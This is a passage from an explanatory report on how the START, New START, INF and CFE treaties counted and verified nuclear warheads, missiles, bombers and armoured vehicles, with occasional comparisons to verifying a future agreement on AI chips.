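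An owner only had to send a notification to move a bomber into the cruise-missile category, where it counted for more. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* explains that "there is no cheating scenario in such a conversion". But a bomber converted to non-nuclear weapons kept its old status until the other side had inspected it or let a 20-day inspection period pass.

### A conventional missile that counted as nuclear

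Cruise missiles were harder to tell apart than bombers. Robert O'Neill notes in his preface to Huisken's study that neither external inspection nor monitoring of test flights reliably reveals a cruise missile's range or type of warhead. SALT II had avoided the warhead question by defining cruise missiles without regard to what they carried. START limited only nuclear ones, so the negotiators had to decide how to treat missiles that their owner said were conventional.

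The treaty treated long-range missiles tested from heavy bombers as nuclear by default. Under Article III, any type first flight-tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988 counted as nuclear, even if its warhead was conventional. A later type was exempt only if it was non-nuclear and distinguishable from the nuclear missiles, so a conventional missile that looked just like a nuclear one still counted as nuclear. The American commentary gives the example of Tacit Rainbow, a non-nuclear missile that the United States first tested from a heavy bomber after the cut-off and later cancelled. It would have been exempt as long as the United States supplied distinguishing features.

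The default put the burden of proof on the owner, who knows what the missile carries and can design it to look different, whereas a foreign analyst would have to guess. It also removed the benefit of ambiguity, because leaving conventional and nuclear missiles looking alike only raised the owner's own count. But honest owners of conventional missiles had to pay to make them look different or accept a count that overstated their nuclear forces.

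When the owner exhibited a new type of conventional missile, inspectors used radiation detectors to confirm that it was non-nuclear and measured its distinguishing features. If the missile came in a container, the escort took it out while the inspectors looked away, but in a way that gave them confidence it was the same missile. The inspectors could use a radiation source to check that the container was not blocking radiation from reaching their detectors. After the exhibition, they could choose up to three such containers in every three-year period to check at the bases whose bombers were not supposed to carry nuclear cruise missiles.

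### Which markers deserved trust

In May 1996 the parties were settling questions about attachment joints, the points where a pylon connects to a bomber. An extra joint might let the bomber carry more missiles. The parties' answers, in the State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) and the later statements filed with it, ranged from physical proof to a promise alone.

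Some American B-52Hs had two additional joints, which the United States said were for an electronic instrument package. It offered to let inspectors measure the distance between the joints to show that neither a long-range nuclear cruise missile nor its pylon would fit. This spacing was a nearly ideal marker because it determined what the joints could hold, the owner could not change it without rebuilding part of the wing, and inspectors could measure it without learning anything about the instruments.

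The barrier on the B-1B was easier to reverse. Covers bonded over its pylon joints helped show that it was not equipped for nuclear cruise missiles. A crew could presumably have removed them, but only by working on each aircraft, and inspectors would check the covers on their next visit. When a design fault made the covers unsafe, the United States told the other parties it would replace them across the whole operational fleet over about six months. It described even the small changes inspectors would notice, including a missing strip of sealant and an open drain hole.

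Russia's Tupolev-95MS16 had a third joint under each wing. The parties recorded only that this joint was not for nuclear cruise missiles and that nobody intended to use it for them. They may have had other reasons to believe this, but the statement included nothing that inspectors could measure.

The United States distinguished some missile stages only by labels. The Minuteman II and Minuteman III used the same first stage, so the United States put permanent decals on the stages, with the Roman numeral II or III, to help inspectors count them. It did the same for its 26 remaining first stages of the older Minuteman I, which had the same dimensions. Russia nevertheless maintained that a Minuteman I was a Minuteman III. The United States replied that the disagreement had "no practical consequences", since the treaty set no numerical limit on either missile when it was not deployed. A decal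 was enough because there was so little to gain from a false label.

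## Warheads attributed to missiles and bombers under START and New START

SALT II limited launchers and bombers. START also limited warheads, to 6,000 on each side. Satellites cannot count warheads, and neither government would let foreign inspectors look inside every missile, so the two sides agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and bomber, counted the launchers and aircraft, and multiplied. New START, which took effect in 2011, kept a fixed number for each bomber but counted the warheads actually on each missile.

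### Counting launchers and multiplying

Under START, a "warhead" was a unit of account. The physical object on top of a missile was a "re-entry vehicle", and a missile could count as more warheads than it had re-entry vehicles, according to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. A database attached to the treaty listed a number of warheads for each existing type of missile, and neither country could put more than that number on a missile. The Soviet Union's 308 heavy ICBMs were listed at ten each, so they counted as 3,080 warheads. By this count, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271, and each had to give up more than 40 per cent.

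The parties also assumed that every launcher held a missile, so an owner could not lower its count by claiming that a silo was empty. They also settled what makes two silos the same type, a question SALT II had left open at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. A START launcher took its type from the missile it had held, and an owner that converted it for a different missile had to make it incapable of launching the old one.

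This method needs little information, but it can count warheads that do not exist. The United States converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles and left their missile compartments in place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), each submarine still counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, or 768 warheads for the four. A hundred empty American silos also still counted because the United States had not destroyed them.

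### Numbers for missiles that did not exist yet

The data base could not list missiles that neither side had built. For those, the count under START's Article III, which FAS reproduces, started from the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which the owner had flight-tested the type. SALT II's type rule had depended only on whether a missile had flown with several independently aimed vehicles, not on how many.

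A government might try to keep a missile's attributed number low by releasing fewer re-entry vehicles in tests than the missile could carry. The bus that carries the vehicles turns towards one aim point, releases a vehicle, and turns towards the next. START counted each release procedure, even if no vehicle came off. A test missile that released three vehicles and repeated the procedure five more times without releasing anything counted as having eight. Motions for releasing decoys did not count, as long as they differed from those for re-entry vehicles. To let the other side check, the treaty required each government to broadcast its missiles' test data, called telemetry, and banned encrypting it on nearly all flights. The Congressional Research Service explains that the data showed how often a missile manoeuvred to release something.

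An owner could still fly a large missile with few warheads and no extra motions, then add more warheads later. This was the worry Senator Glenn had raised in 1978. START's answer was a minimum number based on weight. Throw-weight is the combined weight of everything on the front end of a missile, including the re-entry vehicles, the bus, the guidance system and any decoys. The rule took 40 per cent of a new type's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle the owner had flown on that type, and rounded down. For a throw-weight of 1,050 kilograms and a 100-kilogram re-entry vehicle, this gives:

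0.40 × 1,050 ÷ 100 = 4.2

The missile counted as at least four warheads, even if it had never flown with more than two. If the owner had tested it with six, it counted as six.

The same rule limited which missiles could count as carrying a single warhead. If a missile had a throw-weight of 1,050 kilograms, its one re-entry vehicle had to weigh at least 210 kilograms, or the missile would count as carrying two or more warheads.

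Re-entry vehicles make up about half the throw-weight of modern missiles, so 50 per cent would have been a more accurate figure. It would have attributed five warheads to the missile in the example. Soviet negotiators insisted on 40 per cent because some of their missiles were less efficient, and a higher figure might have attributed more warheads to those missiles than they could carry.

The rule did not automatically cover a missile whose front section had a fundamentally new design. Such a missile counted as carrying the number of warheads it had been flight-tested with until the two sides agreed otherwise. Each side could have only two such types, which limited how much it could gain from this gap.

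### Why bombers counted for less than they carried

START counted most missiles as carrying the largest number of warheads they had flown with, but it counted bombers as carrying far fewer than they could. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it could carry up to 20. Each of the first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind counted as eight, though it could carry up to 16. A bomber equipped only for nuclear bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, though it might carry 16 or more. New START counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead.

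| American bombers | Weapons they could carry | Count under START | Count under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, with 20 cruise missiles each | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 160, with 20 cruise missiles each | 3,200 | 1,700 | 160 |
| 100, with 16 bombs and short-range missiles each | 1,600 | 100 | 100 |

START's discount for cruise-missile carriers applied only to the first 150 American bombers. Each additional bomber counted as carrying the largest number of missiles for which its type and variant was equipped, so the last ten bombers in the middle row count as 20 each. This limit was a concession to the Soviet Union, which had worried that the discount left out too many weapons. Below each side's threshold, the discount could leave out at most 1,500 American cruise missiles and 1,440 Soviet ones, so neither side gained much on the other.

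The American commentary describes these numbers as compromises between two countries that armed their bombers differently. The bombers' slow speed probably mattered too. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and can turn back, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack, and the United States wanted START to put the tightest limits on the Soviet missiles it considered destabilizing.

Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector who looked inside one would find none. New START's negotiators still had to assign each bomber a number of warheads, and the Congressional Research Service calls the number they chose arbitrary.

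Critics thought the discount made New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads misleading. The limit was about 30 per cent below the top of the 1,700 to 2,200 range set by the previous agreement, the 2002 Moscow Treaty, and supporters advertised it as a cut of that size. But it was less than 9 per cent below the bottom of the range, as New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* pointed out, and under the new counting rules the number of deployed weapons might not fall at all. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* called the 30 per cent claim false and added that Russia could load an aircraft with multiple-warhead missiles and count them all as one warhead.

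That aircraft was far-fetched, but real bombers could carry more weapons than they were counted as carrying. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers. Hundreds of them are at bomber bases, where crews could load them within days or weeks.

### Reducing a missile's number

Downloading means keeping a missile but putting fewer warheads on it. START allowed this for existing missile types and lowered the number of warheads attributed to each missile to match. Because a country could store the removed warheads and put them back in a crisis, the treaty restricted downloading in several ways.

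Each side could take credit for at most 1,250 removed warheads at a time. The American Minuteman III and the Soviet SS-N-18, a submarine missile, could make up most of that total. Each side could also remove warheads from two other missile types, but no more than 500 altogether and no more than four per missile. The Soviet Union said it had already cut the SS-N-18 from seven warheads to three before the treaty was signed. The data base listed the missile at three, and the four missing warheads on each deployed missile counted toward the Soviet limit of 1,250.

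The owner also had to keep differently loaded missiles apart. ICBMs of the same type with different attributed numbers could not share a base. For submarine missiles other than the SS-N-18, the two groups had to be in different oceans. If all the submarines that carried a type were in one ocean, the owner had to download every missile of that type or none. An inspector at a base therefore had one number to check for each type, and a missile with extra warheads could not be mistaken for one that was allowed to carry more.

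The last safeguard concerned the platform, the part of the missile that carries the re-entry vehicles. If the owner removed more than two warheads from a missile, or any at all from a Minuteman III, it had to destroy the old platform and fit a new one built for fewer warheads. Restoring the full load would then take new hardware as well as stored warheads.

This safeguard was weaker than it looked because the negotiators never defined the platform, so each side could decide what to destroy, and the treaty provided no way to verify the destruction. A separate rule did more to discourage downloading. If a side downloaded an ICBM type other than the Minuteman III to six warheads, for instance, it could not deploy any new type of ICBM with more than six.

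### Counting re-entry vehicles under covers

Inspectors could check the attributed numbers by looking at missiles, but the shape and structure of a re-entry vehicle are military secrets. Under START, each side could make ten re-entry vehicle inspections a year at short notice, with no more than two at any one base. The inspectors chose a missile, and the host could shield its front end as long as they could still determine the maximum number of re-entry vehicles it might hold. They could confirm that a missile listed at eight warheads had no more than eight, but they might not find out if it had only five, which START did not require them to know.

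New START required an exact count, so the host now had to put a separate cover on each re-entry vehicle, according to the Congressional Research Service. Inspectors could count the covered objects without seeing underneath, so they learned the number, which the host had already declared, but nothing about the design.

The inspection worked because the host had to declare its warheads before it knew which missile would be examined. When the inspectors arrived at a base, the host gave them a list showing how many warheads were on each missile there, and the inspectors then chose one missile to examine. Short notice left the host little time to remove any extra warheads it had hidden.

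Ten missiles a year is a small sample, good for deterring large violations but poor for finding small ones. Suppose a country had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors chose at random from the whole force. The probability that all ten inspections would miss the extra warheads is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the inspectors would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding them within a year. If only one missile in a hundred had extra warheads, that chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

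### Declared loads under New START

The Moscow Treaty limited warheads but had no counting rule, so the United States counted the weapons stored near its bombers, while Russia counted no bomber weapons because none were on the aircraft. Neither country could check the other's total. New START kept counting real warheads on missiles but added definitions, declarations every six months and inspections.

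Under New START, each side also gave a serial number, or unique identifier, to every missile and bomber the treaty covered. START had required this only for mobile ICBMs. When a missile moved to another site, the owner updated the database, and inspectors could read the numbers to check that the missiles at a base belonged there. Critics pointed out that Russia supplied its own list, so the United States could not rule out that Russia had used a number twice. American negotiators answered that inspectors could check the numbers during visits, and that Russia was building only six or seven missiles a year, too few to build up a large hidden reserve.

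New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START. Ten of these took place at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could check both the declared numbers of weapons and the warheads on a missile in one visit. START had required separate inspections for these checks, so the United States considered the two quotas roughly equivalent. Russia also had only about 34 sites subject to inspection, down from 60.

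Telemetry mattered less under New START because a missile's warhead count no longer depended on how many warheads it had carried in flight tests. The United States did not need test data to verify the limits, but the parties agreed to exchange data from up to five launches a year as a gesture of openness. Russia had resisted a broader exchange because it was testing new missiles, while the United States was testing only old ones.

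Type rules had given countries a reason to fill every missile. New START also removed that reason, because it counted only the warheads each missile actually carried. The United States now puts a single warhead on each of its 400 deployed ICBMs, although about half of them could carry three. Filling those would raise the force from 400 warheads to 800. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its own ICBMs. If both countries loaded everything they could, including bombers and submarines, the two deployed arsenals could nearly double. That would be slow and expensive, especially for the American ICBMs, and it would leave submarine crews with fewer options, because every missile they fired would carry a full load.

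### The Trident tubes and B-52s that Russia still wanted to count

New START also capped each country's launchers and bombers at 800, including those not in use. A country could reduce its count by destroying systems or converting them. START had required a country to cut the whole missile section out of a submarine before its tubes stopped counting. New START let a country disable individual tubes by removing the hatch, the surrounding fairing and, if there was one, the gas generator. To convert a bomber, a country could modify the weapons bays and external attachment points, or devise another method.

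The owner might have to demonstrate the result, but the other side had no right to reject the method. This made conversion cheap and left the treaty's consultative commission as a dissatisfied inspector's only recourse.

The United States disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only non-nuclear weapons. Both countries announced in February 2018 that they had met the limits. Russia's Foreign Ministry then objected that the United States had met them only by leaving out these 97 systems, equal to 12 per cent of the ceiling. Russia argued that the conversions were reversible and that it could not confirm that the tubes and aircraft had lost their nuclear role. In March 2019 its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said Russia would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States dealt with the complaint.

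The United States maintained that its conversions complied with the treaty, and the text supports that position. It required the tubes to be incapable of launching ballistic missiles, but it did not require the change to be permanent or give Russia a veto over the method. Putin dropped the condition at the end of 2019, and the two countries extended the treaty by five years in February 2021.

Later events suggest that Russia was right that the conversions could be reversed. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on reopening the converted tubes, to begin after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to expire. But the Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take several months, if not years. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026) still listed 20 working tubes per submarine in October 2026.

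A reversible conversion is less worrying if inspectors can return. Under New START, the United States had to exhibit each of the four Trident submarines that now carry conventional cruise missiles, and Russia could then reinspect them up to six times over the life of the treaty to confirm that nobody had converted them back. An AI agreement that let owners disable chips by changing settings or software would need return visits even more, because an owner could undo those changes much faster than a shipyard can reopen a missile tube.

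### Suspension and expiry

Both sides agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Inspections had not resumed when Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. Russia stopped sharing data on its forces, and the United States did the same in response. Russia said it would still observe the numerical limits.

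From then on, the United States had to estimate Russia's warheads by its own technical means. The State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits. For 2024 it reported that Russia was "probably close" to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The estimate was uncertain because New START counted the warheads actually loaded, which required declarations and inspections, and Russia had ended both. START's rules would have let analysts multiply the launchers they could see by the number of warheads attributed to each.

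In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States gave no formal answer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed no second extension, and for the first time since 1972 no agreement capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces.

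The United States has since maintained that a new agreement should include China. China has refused to join disarmament talks for now, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. In August 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cited a source who said that Moscow and Washington were not discussing the matter and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was more eager in late September, saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" because experts would need a long time to work out the details (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

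On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits on weapons. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) pointed out that their countries have held formal nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010 without any tangible result on arms control.

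## A banned missile and a permitted one from the same factory under the INF Treaty

START and New START set ceilings, so an item that perhaps should not have counted used up some of its owner's allowance but stayed legal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, instead banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

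The most important missile banned by the INF Treaty was the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach Western Europe and most of Asia. The factory that had assembled it, at Votkinsk in the Ural Mountains, continued to assemble the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that looked much the same from outside. A strict type rule would have banned both, so the negotiators instead had to find a way to check whether each missile was an SS-20 or an SS-25.

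| | SS-20 (banned) | SS-25 (permitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 5,000 km | 10,500 km |
| Warheads | 3 | 1 |
| Stages | 2 | 3 |
| Length of second stage | 2.87 m | 3.07 m |

The US On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out the American inspections, described the problem in *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had similar first stages and travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railcars. Soviet negotiators had declared the SS-25 "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable" with the SS-20, but the United States worried that an SS-20 might leave the plant in an SS-25 canister.

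An SS-20 first stage could also have left the factory as the first stage of an SS-25, and the treaty more or less accepted that risk. Its inspection protocol, available on the Federation of American Scientists website, allowed a permitted missile to have only one stage that resembled a stage of a banned missile. An SS-20 needs both its stages to fly, so inspectors could concentrate on the second, where the two missiles differed by 20 centimetres.

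### Thirty inspectors at the factory gate

The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk around the clock for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant. The first 24 arrived on 2 July 1988.

The Soviet Union received matching rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The negotiators chose Magna for reciprocity, since the United States was not building a look-alike there. The 21 Soviet inspectors arrived on the same day. Their gate was busier, with 400 to 500 vehicles entering and leaving each week.

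Both teams used size to decide which vehicles to stop. The two governments set out the final rules in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989 (hosted by the Federation of American Scientists). At Votkinsk, a railcar or a lorry's cargo section shorter than 14 metres could leave without further inspection. For anything longer, the plant gave at least 30 minutes' notice and declared whether it contained a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20.

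If the plant declared no such missile, the inspectors looked inside, and the plant had to show that any container big enough for an SS-20 did not hold one. If it did declare a missile, the inspectors measured the canister and could X-ray part of the contents. Eight times a year, they could also have the end of a canister opened and look in with flashlights.

Opening eight canisters would not have been enough by itself. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and one had been an SS-20, inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding it. X-raying every missile would avoid this reliance on chance.

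The 14-metre threshold suited a plant that shipped whole missiles, but a single SS-20 second stage would have fitted easily in a vehicle that the inspectors had to let through. The Soviet Union would then have needed to assemble the missile at another site, where no inspectors monitored the gate. The threshold at Magna was much stricter, at 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, because inspectors there were looking for a single Pershing II stage.

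### An X-ray that left out the middle

The United States wanted to see enough of the missile to identify it, but the Soviet Union did not want its newest intercontinental missile X-rayed from end to end. They compromised on X-raying a 3.39-metre section, consisting of the second stage plus 25 centimetres on one side and 7 centimetres on the other.

Even there, the image covered only the areas more than 69.5 centimetres above and below the missile's centre line, out to the canister wall. These two strips showed the edges of the motor casing but very little of what was inside the motor. Inspectors could see where the casing's straight sides began to curve inward, and so measure the stage's length. Each pixel represented about 7 millimetres, so a 20-centimetre difference would span nearly 28 pixels.

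The plant's staff could check where the Americans aimed the beam. They put markers on the railcar to show where the beam should turn on and off, and could shield the rest of the missile. They also attached radiation detectors inside and outside the permitted zone. If the beam had strayed outside it, the inspectors had to erase the image and start again while the Soviet side watched.

One rule favoured the plant more than the inspectors. If the X-ray machine broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the missile could leave without a scan, unless the plant had caused the fault or neither side could have prevented it. The rule kept an unreliable machine from stopping a legal production line, but it also meant that the inspectors could lose a scan when their own equipment failed.

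### The railcar that waited nine days

Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed imaging devices, but the two sides took a long time to agree on how to operate one. The American machine, called CargoScan, was still not working when the inspectors had been at Votkinsk for a year. The United States declared it ready in February 1990, but Soviet officials disagreed, citing concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. Lifflander (2015), who was an inspector there, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that they also worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel and what design details they might reveal.

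On 1 March a railcar left the plant carrying a missile. The Americans measured it and asked for a scan, and the Soviet officials refused. The two sides moved the railcar into a nearby building and watched it together while their governments argued. Two American newspaper columnists claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors. Lifflander says the guards had rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and at one point put them on the floor to join in throwing a foam football.

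The Soviet Defence Ministry fined the factory for late deliveries caused by the delay. By Lifflander's account, factory officials put the bill at $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would contribute. An AI inspection that stopped a data centre from serving its customers would create the same kind of financial pressure, probably within hours.

On 9 March the Soviet officials announced that the missile was leaving. The American commander protested that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. The commander also had photographs taken and asked to see inside the canister. The plant's staff opened it, and the inspectors counted three stages, which indicated an SS-25. Two more missiles left the same day after a manual inspection but no X-ray, according to the agency's history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

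US Secretary of State James Baker formally protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scan. By the end of the month CargoScan was in regular use. Lifflander reports that the United States classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

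The outcome was a success for the treaty, partly because inspectors could also open the canister, which gave them good evidence about the first missile. The two sides had also already practiced settling technical disputes in the treaty's Special Verification Commission. But the dispute also shows how long it can take to get equipment working after a treaty grants the right to use it. For the first 20 months of inspections at Votkinsk, missiles left the plant without being X-rayed.

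### Counting neutrons at the bases

The Soviet Union planned to turn some of its SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. A missile already in its canister on a launcher could not go through the machine at Votkinsk, so the inspectors needed portable equipment to tell the two missiles apart. The plutonium in a nuclear warhead gives off neutrons, some of which pass through the missile and its canister. The inspectors could measure these neutrons because the SS-20's three warheads produce a different pattern from the SS-25's one.

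Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed the detector. The later version, which the two sides listed for START in a text of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, used helium-3 surrounded by polyethylene. The plastic slows fast neutrons so that the helium can capture them, and the device counts each capture. Because the neutrons have been slowed, the counts give very little information about their original energies, which makes the device a poor tool for studying a warhead's design.

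The inspectors first needed reference detector readings for each type of missile. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Under the agreed procedure, the Soviet side presented nine canisters of each type and the Americans chose two. While the Americans watched, Soviet staff took readings at 57 points on a half-metre grid under the front of each canister, and at other points above and beside it. The Americans waited until the readings were finished to choose one canister of each type to open, to confirm that it held the missile the Soviet side had declared. Both governments signed the results and kept a copy.

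In later inspections, the Americans chose up to ten of the points below the canister and measured up to four more along the top. The missile passed if every reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 reference value; otherwise, the host had to open the canister. Even if every missile passed, the inspectors chose one canister for the host to open before they left.

A tolerance of 50 per cent was workable because the two missiles' neutron readings were far apart. If each of the SS-20's three warheads gave off as many neutrons as the SS-25's single warhead, the total would be 200 per cent above the reference value. Real warheads vary, so the two sides relied on measured patterns instead of this arithmetic. An SS-20 without its warheads would also have failed the test, because its readings would have been far too low. A host that wanted to shield three warheads would have had to imitate the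 pattern of one at points it could not predict.

The Soviet Union, as host, still had to trust a foreign instrument next to its nuclear weapons, so the United States brought in three detectors and let it choose one to buy and examine for 30 days. Soviet specialists could also partly dismantle the other two. Afterwards the detectors stayed in tamper-proof containers, in a store that neither side could enter alone, so the inspectors could be fairly confident that nobody had altered them.

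*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia, noted that this was the treaty's only check on the weapons' nuclear components. According to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*, inspectors under START and New START later used the same equipment design to confirm that objects were not nuclear. It stayed in use until spare parts were so scarce that engineers were phoning retired suppliers for them.

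### What the gate could not show

The checks at Votkinsk were strong because inspectors measured one difference between the two missiles at a place the missiles had to pass. The plant had one rail line and one road out, and the treaty banned aircraft from landing inside the fence except in emergencies. To defeat the X-ray, the Soviet Union would have had to rebuild the SS-20's second stage, which would have produced a new missile that needed flight tests.

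None of this could reveal an SS-20 assembled at another plant. The short-notice inspections covered only sites that a government declared or had previously declared, so the United States depended on its satellites and other intelligence to find anything else. The treaty also bound only the two superpowers. West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria destroyed their own shorter-range missiles by 2002, but *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that they did so outside the treaty's verification system.

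The inspection rights ended in 2001, but the ban had no end date. A few years later, according to American intelligence, Russia secretly began developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729.

### The 9M729 and the problem of range

The United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014, without naming the missile or giving its evidence. It named the missile in 2017. Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained the accusation in November 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

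Coats said that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher, flying it well over 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed such a test if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher on land, flying it less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile of banned range on a mobile launcher. The United States applied a type rule, under which every missile of that type, and every launcher of the type that had fired it, was illegal.

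Russia called the claims "fabrications". After the United States published the name, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it had flown or could fly a banned distance. It described the 9M729 as an upgraded missile for its short-range Iskander system and said that a test at maximum range in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres. The new missile was slightly longer than the permitted 9M728, but Russia said the extra length held a larger warhead and guidance system, not more fuel.

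Independent analysts could not settle the matter from outside. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control expert, suspected that the missile was an extended version of the 9M728 that had a range of about 2,000 kilometres and probably looked the same. Another analyst, Pavel Podvig, was fairly confident that Russia had not deliberately and blatantly broken the treaty.

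One long flight proves that a missile can fly far, but a short flight doesn't establish its maximum range, because the crew may have loaded less fuel or ended the flight early. Russia's 480-kilometre test therefore could not have shown that the 9M729 complied with the treaty, however accurately anyone measured it. A government would have the same difficulty if it demonstrated a small training run on a large group of AI chips to prove that they couldn't do a bigger one.

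An inspection of the missile might have helped more. An article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia show a 9M729 to American experts, who could measure features such as the fuel tank while Russia covered the rest. Tank size limits how far a missile can fly, although the engine, weight and flight path matter too. This would have come closest to the method used at Votkinsk, but there the two governments had agreed before any dispute on which difference would distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one.

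In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate its short range if the United States would show that American launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused and said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Eight days later Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press. American and other NATO officials stayed away, objecting that a canister on a stand could not show how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. It said that Russia had by then deployed several battalions of the missile.

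## Armoured vehicles listed as look-alikes in the CFE Treaty

The inspectors at Votkinsk had only two missiles to tell apart, but Europe's armies had dozens of kinds of armoured vehicle. The armies often built a troop carrier, a command post and a radio vehicle on the same hull. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which 22 states signed in Paris in November 1990, limited the troop carriers but not the other two. It listed those by name as "look-alikes", and states still had to declare them and let inspectors look inside.

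The 22 states belonged either to NATO or to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. One of the treaty's main aims was to leave neither alliance able to launch a surprise attack. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993).

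The armoured combat vehicles were mostly two kinds of troop carrier. An armoured personnel carrier takes an infantry squad into battle and usually has nothing heavier than a machine gun. An infantry fighting vehicle also carries a squad but has a cannon of at least 20 millimetres, and the soldiers can normally fire from inside.

A strict type rule would have made an army at its limit give up a troop carrier for each command post it kept. But if armies could have declared for themselves which vehicles were command posts, they could have hidden troop carriers among them.

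### An exemption for named models

Article II defined a look-alike as a vehicle that had the same chassis as a troop carrier limited by the treaty and a similar exterior, but had no cannon or gun of 20 millimetres or more and was built so as "not to permit the transportation of a combat infantry squad". The last condition, which was based on what the vehicle could do rather than its declared purpose, mattered most because many personnel carriers had no large gun either.

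A look-alike could still be dangerous, because the exemption meant only that the vehicle could not do the job covered by the limit on troop carriers. The exempt versions of the American M113 included some with anti-tank missiles and others with 81-millimetre mortars. A version with a 107-millimetre mortar was exempt as a vehicle, but its mortar counted as artillery.

Every version of a listed troop carrier counted as a troop carrier unless the treaty's Protocol on Existing Types named it as a look-alike. The protocol named about 20 look-alike versions of one Soviet carrier, the BTR-60. An American commentary hosted by FAS describes look-alikes as "subject to, but not limited by, the Treaty".

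Each country supplied photographs of its look-alikes from the side, front and top, with a gauge marked in half-metres for scale. For look-alikes, unlike other equipment, it also had to supply an interior photograph showing the feature that distinguished the vehicle from a troop carrier.

A state could not add to the lists by itself. When it brought a new version into service, it had to notify the other states, and the treaty's Joint Consultative Group then considered whether to update the lists. The group decided by consensus, so any member could block a new exemption. Under START, by contrast, the owner chose the features that distinguished its own bombers.

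### What inspectors could see

Every December, each state told the others how many look-alikes of each type its units had and where those units were. Inspectors arriving at a base therefore had a declared number to check.

Inspectors could have a look-alike's doors and hatches opened and look in from outside to check that it could not carry a squad. They could bring flashlights, tape measures and cameras. The host could cover sensitive equipment, which weakened the check only a little, because a rack of radios under a cloth still fills the space where soldiers would sit. But a cloth could also hide folded seats, so a large cover would have been a good reason to ask questions.

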